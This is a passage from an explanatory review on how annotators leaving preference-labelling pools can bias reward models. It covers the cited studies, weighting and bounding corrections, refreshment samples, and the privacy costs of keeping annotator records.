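To decide whom to remove, the researchers applied a different measure to PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance within random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference. This measure can also penalise good judgment, because an annotator who rates mild and dangerous prompts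 on the same theme very differently will have a high ratio.

Removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. It also raised the average harm rating by about 6.6 points. The paper reports a shift of over 13 points, but that figure (13.19) is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing half the pool moves the overall average by only half that gap.

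The 18.6 percent figure should also be read with some caution. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. In an appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts when drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators and 11 when drawing only from the less consistent half. These counts are hard to reconcile with a single figure of 18.6 percent. Some verdicts would also flip by chance. If 52 of 100 annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will have a majority that disagrees more than a quarter of the time. Comparing the results with those from random halves would show how many flips were due to inconsistency.

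Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the annotators deliberately, so their result shows that verdicts depend on whom the analyst counts. It does not show what happens when people quit, and is closer to a case where a buyer removes annotators. A vendor that dismissed annotators for low self-consistency could unintentionally make its pool stricter about harm. Demographic checks might miss the change, because traits such as age, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. However, the annotators rated prompts instead of comparing answers, and the researchers did not test the effect on a reward model.

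### Drawing different people from the same pool

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of participants affects which language model gets chosen. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 participants, took the model each group had rated highest out of 21, and calculated how well it suited the wider population. Smaller groups more often picked a model that others liked less, so losing annotators can do harm even when they leave at random.

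Among US participants, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Groups of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-White people worse.

Model rankings also varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Part of this is probably noise, because PRISM had only about 60 participants from Asia, and even random draws of 100 people produced very different rankings. The exercise also ranked finished models and did not train a reward model. Reward models trained on similar draws might differ less, since each can learn from everyone's judgments of many kinds of answer.

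*PrefMoE* (2026) tested reward models for simulated movement tasks, keeping the number of labels fixed while the pool grew from 10 annotators to 100. Several existing methods performed worse with the larger pool because annotators applied conflicting criteria. This is compatible with the PRISM result, though it seems to contradict it. A movement task has an agreed goal, so different opinions about it mostly hurt performance, whereas PRISM measures how well a model suits people who want different things. A developer who tests a reward model only on tasks with agreed answers could therefore mistake the loss of dissenting annotators for an improvement.

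Sampling whole annotators imitates attrition better than sampling individual labels, because when a person leaves, all their future labels disappear together. For experiments with less data, *ResponseRank* (2025) shuffled MultiPref's annotators and added one person's labels at a time until it had enough. Drawing labels individually could have left only one or two per person. An analyst who knew when each annotator last worked could remove people in that order instead of at random.

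*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests a worst case by searching for the few labels that most influence a Bradley-Terry ranking of language models, removing them and recalculating the ranking. As the title indicates, this can change which models rank highest. Annotators who leave are unlikely to have supplied exactly those labels, so the test is more useful when a ranking passes it. If removing up to 2 percent of the labels can never change the top models, then losing all the labels from an annotator who supplied less than 2 percent can't change them either.

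### Replacing one group with another

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned seven language models on one group's feedback at a time. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), without a separate reward model.

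| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The differences were statistically significant but small, at 3 to 5 percentage points, and they came from replacing an entire group, whereas attrition normally changes only part of a pool. In the previous section's two-group example, a year of unequal departures raised one group's share of the labels by 15 points. If the effect on a model is proportional to the group's share, a shift of that size between men and women would change toxicity by about 0.005.

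Ali and colleagues found that the way they handled disagreement between annotators affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. Training on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. That gap is more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, possibly in part because it left less data to train on.

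Agreement was low among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity), even though the differences between groups were small. If the people who leave a pool have unusual tastes for their group, their departure could have a larger effect than these demographic comparisons suggest. GPT-4o-mini, an AI model, scored the final answers, so the results don't show whether members of each group would have noticed a difference.

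### Estimating each annotator's bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, modelled the differences between annotators directly. Their method adds a term to DPO for how much an annotator favours a particular feature, such as length. Let d be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. Annotator k then judges answers as if each had the score

r + θ(k) × d

where r is the answer's quality and θ(k) is the annotator's bias. If two answers are equally good and only the first is long, an annotator with a θ of 0.8 prefers the long one 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 percent, of the time. Ordinary DPO has no such term, so it treats the preference as evidence that long answers are better.

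To test the method on known biases, the researchers signed answers with female or male names that were typically Black or White, and simulated 60 annotators biased towards some of the names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a female name from about 0.50 to 0.96. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of such shifts.

They then trained two models on MultiPref, with labels from 227 real annotators. The table gives the average length of the models' answers in tokens (words or pieces of words).

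| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | 310 |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO, one bias term for everyone | 341 | 344 |
| BA-DPO, a term for each annotator | 335 | 347 |

BA-DPO removed 45 to 51 percent of the added length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so there is no correct length to aim for, and the researchers also checked how well the models predicted labels they had not trained on. With ordinary DPO, the smaller model was 13 percentage points more accurate when the two answers differed in length than when they didn't, which suggests it had learned to rely on length. BA-DPO cut this gap to 2 points or less.

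Information about who gave each label made almost no difference to the final model. The language model is not told which annotator will judge its answer, so it can reflect only the annotators' average bias. Attrition can change that average. In principle, BA-DPO could adjust for the change, but only for features the developer has specified. The researchers removed no annotators, so they did not test this.

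Ferrara and colleagues also proved that votes alone can't determine the average bias. If every annotator favours long answers equally, the labels look the same as if long answers really were better. Someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as bias, and by default BA-DPO keeps the favoured feature about as common as it was before preference training.

The labels determine how annotators' biases differ from one another only if shared comparisons link the annotators. Two annotators are linked if they have judged the same pair of answers and only one of those answers has the feature, or if a chain of such overlaps connects them. Turnover can break the chain. If everyone who worked in January has left by June and the newcomers judge only new answers, the proof no longer guarantees that the two groups' biases can be compared.

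### Are reward models robust to a change of people?

The OpenAI and demographic tests suggest that a moderate change of annotators has little effect on a reward model's average performance, but the PRISM draws and the harm ratings suggest that it can change the model's decisions where people's values differ. These findings are compatible because averages mostly reflect comparisons on which people agree. A reward model could lose a third of its annotators and keep almost all its accuracy, yet still reverse its rankings of responses to questions about politics, safety or the right amount of detail.

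The evidence on both sides is also limited, because the most reassuring result comes from contractors whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreement, and the most worrying results come from studies that trained no reward model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did examine reward models and found them poorly aligned with the opinions of several demographic groups. But some of that misalignment may predate preference training, so the finding doesn't show how much the choice of annotators contributed.

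Moderate attrition probably does little harm to a reward model used for tasks with widely shared standards. This is much less certain for contested subjects, and average accuracy is the wrong measure for checking them.

### People who came back after two years

PRISM can now be used to test this with people who chose for themselves whether to return. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original 1,500 participants took part again about two years later. They resembled the original group in most recorded respects, but not in age. The table compares the number of participants in each age band in the two studies.

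| Age | Original participants | Participants two years later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
| 25–34 | 454 | 141 | 31% |
| 35–44 | 237 | 91 | 38% |
| 45–54 | 208 | 79 | 38% |
| 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
| 65 and over | 106 | 44 | 42% |

If the second study recorded ages again, some of the youngest participants had moved into the next age band, but ageing can't explain the high figure for people aged 55 to 64. Even so, the share of participants aged 18 to 24 fell by only 5 percentage points, from 20 to 15 percent. If this group preferred an answer 20 points more often than everyone else, the drop would move the average by 1 point. A larger effect would have to come from preferences that don't follow age.

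The returning participants compared several models blind. When choosing among four first responses, they picked a model trained on feedback from the whole PRISM pool 28.5 percent of the time, the same model without that training 22.0 percent, and a version adapted to their own earlier ratings 31.8 percent. The personal version scored only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Feedback from people who never returned evidently didn't ruin the model for those who did. But much of the pooled model's advantage came from its longer answers, so the result may reflect a shared preference for length more than agreement about values.

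Attrition raises the opposite question of how well a model trained only on the returning participants would serve the other 970. Researchers could set aside 300 of the 970 for testing, then train one reward model on the 530 who returned and another on 530 people in the original proportions (187 who returned and 343 who didn't). Comparing the two models on the 300 would show how much accuracy drops on average when the training data leaves out people who didn't return. Researchers could also count how often the two models score different answers highest on the same controversial prompts, since average accuracy might hide these reversals.

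Declining an invitation two years after a single session differs from quitting a continuing job, and some participants may never have received an invitation. But people would be missing from the training data mostly because of their own choices and circumstances, which is not true of any of the other tests.

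## Detecting and correcting the effect of annotators who leave

Survey researchers have long dealt with similar losses, because many surveys question the same panel repeatedly. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) warn in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that a panel's own data cannot show whether attrition has biased the results, because the later answers of people who left are missing. A labelling vendor can assess this bias better than most survey teams, because it has the leavers' earlier labels and chooses which comparisons annotators see.

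### Checking whether the pool has shifted

The simplest check compares the early labels of annotators who later left with those of annotators who stayed, on the same items. In the earlier example, the pool has two groups of 500 annotators. One group prefers a detailed answer to a short one 60 percent of the time, and the other does so 35 percent of the time. After a year, 407 annotators remain. In their first week, those 407 chose the detailed answer 51.3 percent of the time, and the 593 who later left chose it 44.9 percent of the time. Multiplying the 6.5-point gap by the share who left, 0.593, gives 3.8 points, which is the full change in the pool's preference for detailed answers.

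If each annotator judged only one such comparison, the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points, and an analyst would have about an even chance of finding the gap statistically significant. Ten comparisons each would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, compared members who left a US internet panel with those who stayed. The panel lost 904 of its 4,207 members between two waves. Those who left had scored 0.6 points lower on a numeracy test with a standard deviation of 10. Adjusting for age and other characteristics reduced the gap to 0.3 points, and it was no longer significant.

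Early labels cannot reveal a change that came later, such as a shift in taste under stress shortly before someone quits.

Comparing labels from different months is harder because the answers being judged also change. The vendor can solve this problem with anchor items, a fixed set of comparisons mixed into every cohort's ordinary work. The set should include contested comparisons, since nearly everyone answers an obvious one the same way. If 500 annotators in January and 500 others in December each judged ten anchors that set detail against brevity, a shift of 3.8 points would be about three standard errors.

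The closest published practice is probably the use of golden questions to monitor preference annotators, as in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). Golden questions measure effort, whereas anchors measure taste, but one of the paper's models helps to distinguish the two by multiplying the difference in reward between two answers by a commitment level between 0 and 1. If a fully committed annotator prefers an answer 73 percent of the time, one with a commitment of 0.5 prefers it 62 percent of the time, and one with a commitment of 0 chooses at random. Lower effort therefore moves the result towards 50 percent but never past it. If support for an anchor answer falls from 60 percent in one cohort to 40 percent in the next, carelessness alone cannot be the cause.

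If the pool is small, the developer should also check how much the reward model depends on individual annotators. The developer can retrain the model once for each prolific annotator, leaving out that person's labels, and count how many contested comparisons get a different winner. Some winners will change because the model has less data, so the developer should also retrain with the same number of labels removed at random and compare the counts.

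*RE-PO* (2025) suggests that the weight given to each annotator can matter a good deal. It estimates the reliability of each annotator in MultiPref and gives less weight to the less reliable ones. On a standard benchmark, this raised one model's win rate from 39.3 to 44.4 percent and another's from 26.4 to 28.8 percent. However, the method infers reliability from the labels, so it might treat unusual tastes as errors. Its weights also don't account for who is likely to leave.

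### Weighting the annotators who remain

If the pool has shifted, the best-known correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each remaining person more heavily the less likely someone like them was to remain. Let π be the probability that an annotator is still active, and give each active annotator a weight of 1/π. An annotator with preference y then contributes y/π with probability π, and nothing otherwise. The expected contribution is

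π × (y/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = y

An annotator's weighted contribution equals, on average, what that annotator would have contributed if nobody could leave. The weighted total for the remaining annotators therefore equals, on average, the total for the full pool.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Still active after a year | 266 | 141 |
| Probability of remaining | 0.531 | 0.282 |
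| Weight | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| Weighted number (approximate) | 500 | 500 |
| Preference for the detailed answer | 60% | 35% |

The weights restore the groups' equal shares and return the pooled preference from 51.3 percent to 47.5 percent. To train a reward model with these weights, the developer multiplies each label's loss by the annotator's weight on the day the label was made. A label from the first week has a weight of about 1, while one from the second group at the end of the year has a weight of 3.54.

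Unequal weights make the estimate less precise because it depends more on fewer people. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. In the example it is about 369, so the 407 annotators provide as much information as 369 equally weighted ones, and the standard error rises by only 5 percent.

A model that predicts exit can supply the weights. In the discrete-time survival model, the probability of remaining is the product of (1 − λ) over all the months so far, where λ is each month's predicted hazard. An annotator with a hazard of 10 percent a month has a 0.28 probability of remaining after a year, and so a weight of 1/0.28, or about 3.5.

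The predicted risks have to be accurate in size as well as correctly ranked. If the model predicted half the true hazard for everyone, the weights after a year would be about 1.4 and 1.9, and the weighted preference would be 49.5 percent. The model would have the same AUC as one with correct hazards but would remove only about half of the bias.

### When weights do not help

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI models for drug discovery, gives three conditions for this kind of weighting. Applied to annotators, the conditions are that the analyst can estimate each person's probability of staying, that leaving is unrelated to preferences among people with the same recorded traits, and that every kind of person has some chance of staying.

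If the vendor has not recorded which group each annotator belongs to, it can only give everyone the same weight, 1,000/407, and the pooled preference stays at 51.3 percent. The vendor may not be able to infer the groups from the labels either. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

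If the vendor has a trait that matches the true group for 80 percent of annotators in each group, weighting by that trait gives 50.0 percent, which removes only about a third of the bias.

A test from another field gave a similar result. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines how well language models' written reasoning reflects the way they reach their answers. Measuring this only on correctly answered problems overstated the result by about 7 percentage points. The figure for all problems was known, so the paper could check how well weighting recovered it. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem removed 23 percent of the error, or 34 percent with a more flexible estimate of the probability of a correct answer. The number of steps evidently captured only part of the difference between the correctly answered problems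 and the rest.

Weighting also fails when everyone in a group has left, because there is nobody to weight. Even a few remaining members may not be enough. If only five members of the second group remained, each would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size of the whole pool would fall from 369 to about 20. The unusual preferences of one of those five could then noticeably change the result.

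It is unclear which traits a vendor should use, but age would be a sensible one to start with. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 language models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Older participants in PRISM were also more likely to return after two years.

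Raj found much less in PRISM when relating six traits, including age, education and politics, to how people used the rating scale. Only the relationship between gender and how generously people rated passed a strict test, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation. Generosity doesn't affect which answer a person prefers, so this doesn't contradict the results on age. But it suggests that people with the same demographic traits can judge very differently.

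Petrova and colleagues, who work for the participant-recruitment company Prolific, adjusted their results to match census data rather than the original participants. A developer might also prefer such a target if the original pool never resembled the model's users.

Nobody appears to have published a reward model whose training labels were weighted by the annotators' chances of leaving. The nearest work on preference data, *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), deals with missing comparisons rather than missing annotators. It ranks language models when people have judged only some pairs of answers. It predicts people's preferences, optionally with an AI judge's help, and then uses the observed labels to correct for errors in the predictions. The method assumes that whether a label is missing depends only on the recorded context, such as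 the prompt. Extending it to attrition would mean adding the annotator's traits and history to that context, and the assumption would still fail if people left because of tastes that the records don't capture.

### New recruits as a source of evidence

Survey teams can learn about unrecorded causes of attrition from a refreshment sample, a new random sample of people who answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel. If a vendor's remaining January recruits prefer the detailed answer 51 percent of the time in December, and new recruits from the same population prefer it 47 percent of the time, the people who left may have had different tastes. A general change in taste should have affected both groups, but a year of labelling could have changed the January recruits.

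Deng and colleagues show how much such a sample adds. Consider three yes-or-no facts about each person: whether they preferred answer a in January, whether they would prefer it in December, and whether they stayed. There are eight possible combinations, and the stayers' labels give the shares for four of them. The leavers' January labels, the refreshment sample's December labels, and the fact that all shares add up to 1 provide three more equations. With seven equations and eight unknowns, the analyst still needs an assumption. The usual one is

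log(odds of staying) = α₀ + α₁Y₁ + α₂Y₂

where Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 if the person prefers a in January and December, and 0 otherwise. This is a joint model, because the analyst estimates people's answers and their chance of staying together. If α₂ is zero, the earlier answer explains the attrition and ordinary weighting would work. If it isn't, leaving depends on answers that nobody observed.

In simulations with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 new people, Deng and colleagues compared this joint model with a simpler one that set α₂ to zero. For one type of person, the true chance of a "yes" in the second wave was about 57 percent. The joint model's average estimates also imply 57 percent, while the simpler model's imply 63 percent.

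The joint model gave wrong estimates, implying about 53 percent, when the researchers made staying depend on the combination of the two answers, which the formula rules out. Staying could depend on the combination in a labelling pool if annotators whose tastes had changed under stress were especially likely to quit, while annotators who had always held those tastes were not.

*Bayesian Latent Pattern Mixture Models for Handling Attrition in Panel Studies* (Si, 2015) extends joint models that use refreshment samples to surveys with many multiple-choice questions. Joint models also exist for panels without refreshment samples, but Deng and colleagues point out that these require strong, untestable assumptions.

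Franguridi and colleagues use a simpler calculation called raking. It starts with a table of the stayers' answers in both waves, scales the rows to match everyone's first answers, scales the columns to match the refreshment sample's answers, and repeats the two scalings until the rows and columns both match. In a simulation with about 30 percent attrition, the true covariance between the two answers was 0.40. Ignoring attrition gave 0.29 on average, and raking gave 0.38. The simulated people left in the way the method assumes, so this is a favourable test.

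Their real panel shows why the refreshment sample must come from the same population as the original panel. The share of college graduates was 42 percentage points lower in the refreshment sample than among those who stayed. Attrition of 21.5 percent can change a share by at most 21.5 points, so something else must explain much of the gap, such as how the researchers drew the sample or measured education.

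A vendor's usual replacements are a poor refreshment sample. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that substitutes in surveys tend to resemble respondents rather than nonrespondents. To get a useful sample, a vendor would have to use the original recruitment channels and screening test, and have the recruits judge the anchor items before any of them quit.

### Bounds without assumptions about the leavers

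An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can still calculate the range of possible answers. Horowitz and Manski (1995) proposed this for surveys in which some people don't respond, and Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. If a share q of the pool has left and a share S of the stayers prefer answer a, the preference of the full pool lies between

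(1 − q)S and (1 − q)S + q

If a pool has lost 20 percent of its members and 55 percent of the stayers prefer answer a, the share of the original pool that prefers a is between 44 percent, if every leaver would have preferred b, and 64 percent, if every leaver would have preferred a. The reward for a minus the reward for b could therefore be anything from −0.24 to +0.58, so the labels do not establish which answer the original pool preferred.

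The same formula shows which majorities hold whatever the leavers would have preferred. With 20 percent attrition, a majority for a among the stayers is also a majority in the full pool if it exceeds 62.5 percent. With 40 percent attrition, the threshold is 83.3 percent. For a closer result, the analyst can calculate how low support for a among the leavers would have to be to remove its majority. In the 55 percent case, it would have to be 30 percent or lower. If the leavers' early labels on similar comparisons show 50 percent support, a reversal looks unlikely.

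Manski describes a trade-off in which stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. Collecting more data can narrow the range without stronger assumptions. Suppose the vendor contacted a random sample of leavers and offered to pay them to judge the anchors again. If half agreed, the judgments of only about 10 percent of the original pool would remain unknown, and the range for each anchor would be about 10 points wide instead of 20, apart from sampling error.

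Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, narrowed such ranges by about 89 percent in a partly simulated test on missing customer ratings. They used a language model to judge how satisfied each customer was from a transcript of the conversation. The judgments can be inaccurate, as long as they are unrelated to whether the rating is missing among customers with the same true rating. The method would be harder to apply to annotators who leave, because they never saw the later comparisons and there is no equivalent of the transcript. A language model would have to guess their missing labels from their earlier labels and written reasons.

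A vendor that runs an experiment can use a method from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008). Lee studied whether a US job-training programme raised wages, which are observable only for people with jobs. The programme changed who had a job, so comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups could mislead. Lee removes the surplus of observed people from the group with more of them, once from the top of the wage distribution and, separately, once from the bottom. The two comparisons give bounds on the programme's effect. After four years, the bounds on the wage effect were −3.7 and 11.2 percent, compared with worst-case bounds of −75 and 80 percent.

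For example, a vendor might ask a random 100 of 200 annotators to explain their choices in writing. Of these 100, 60 stay, and 36 of those 60 prefer answer a. Of the other 100, 80 stay, and 44 of those 80 prefer a. Writing seems to raise support for a from 55 to 60 percent. To make the groups comparable, the analyst removes 20 of the 80. If all 20 preferred b, support for a among the remaining 60 is 73 percent, and if all 20 preferred a, it is 40 percent. The effect of writing therefore lies between −13 and +20 percentage points, while the worst-case range is −28 to +32.

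The narrower range requires random assignment and assumes that the writing task doesn't cause anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. It applies only to annotators who would stay with or without the task.

### Paying likely leavers to stay

Predicting which annotators will leave could also help a vendor retain them. In *Recurring Turking*, Turner, Eberz and Martinovic (2021) asked 187 Mechanical Turk workers to complete a four-minute task every day for 31 days. They tried three pay schemes, paid workers immediately after each task and sent reminders to their phones. They report that their design choices had a statistically significant effect on keeping workers engaged. The task involved swiping and scrolling on a phone, so the study doesn't show whether such measures preserve a range of opinions.

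Using an incentive to keep annotators reduces bias only if the people it keeps resemble those who still leave. Suppose the vendor in the two-group example offers a bonus to the second group, which leaves faster. The bonus keeps 100 of the group's 500 members for the whole year and has no effect on the other 400. After a year the pool has 479 members instead of 407.

| Annotators who respond to the bonus | Pooled preference after a year | Bias |
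|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51.3% | 3.8 points |
| Have the same tastes as the rest of the second group | 48.9% | 1.4 points |
| Prefer the detailed answer 55% of the time, the rest 30% | 51.9% | 4.4 points |

In the last row, the bonus improves retention but increases the bias. This could happen if the people who most need the money also have different tastes. A vendor can test this by offering the bonus to a random half of the likely leavers and later giving the anchors to everyone still active. If the bonus keeps more people and the two halves answer differently, it has probably changed the mix of tastes, though it might also have changed how individuals judge. The vendor could compare each half's answers with labels from before the offer to see which is closer to the original pool.

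### Records and privacy

These methods require records that many vendors may not keep or share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably include annotator identifiers, and that detailed task-assignment logs are often missing.

| Record | Use | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting pseudonymous identifier | Linking a person's early and late labels | Builds a long record of one person's opinions |
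| Time of each label | Estimating when people leave and weighting labels by date | Reveals working hours and possibly illness or religious holidays |
| Tasks offered | Telling exit from a lack of work | Shows when someone refused work |
| Reason for leaving | Separating exit from removal | May reveal health, family or workplace problems |
| Traits at registration | Estimating weights | May include age, country or politics |

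A vendor can estimate which annotators were likely to stay only if it records their traits before anyone leaves and keeps the records afterwards. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey in which the researchers could weight the respondents because they also knew the field, publication record and previous AI use of everyone who hadn't replied.

Replacing names with codes only partly protects annotators. In a pool of 40 people, an annotator's country, age band and working hours may be enough to identify them, and their labels on political or medical questions can reveal sensitive opinions. A vendor could also misuse a prediction that someone will leave, for instance by giving that person less work.

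One partial solution is for the vendor to keep the traits and send the buyer only a weight for each label. The weights should be coarse, because in the two-group example a weight of 3.54 would reveal which group an annotator belonged to. For anchors, the buyer needs only the totals for each cohort, such as how many people chose each answer and how many of them later left. Totals also help when annotators ask the vendor to delete their data. People who ask may have unusual views, so deleting their records could bias the comparison between leavers and stayers. The vendor can still make that comparison if it calculates the totals first and the cohorts are large enough that the totals don't identify anyone.
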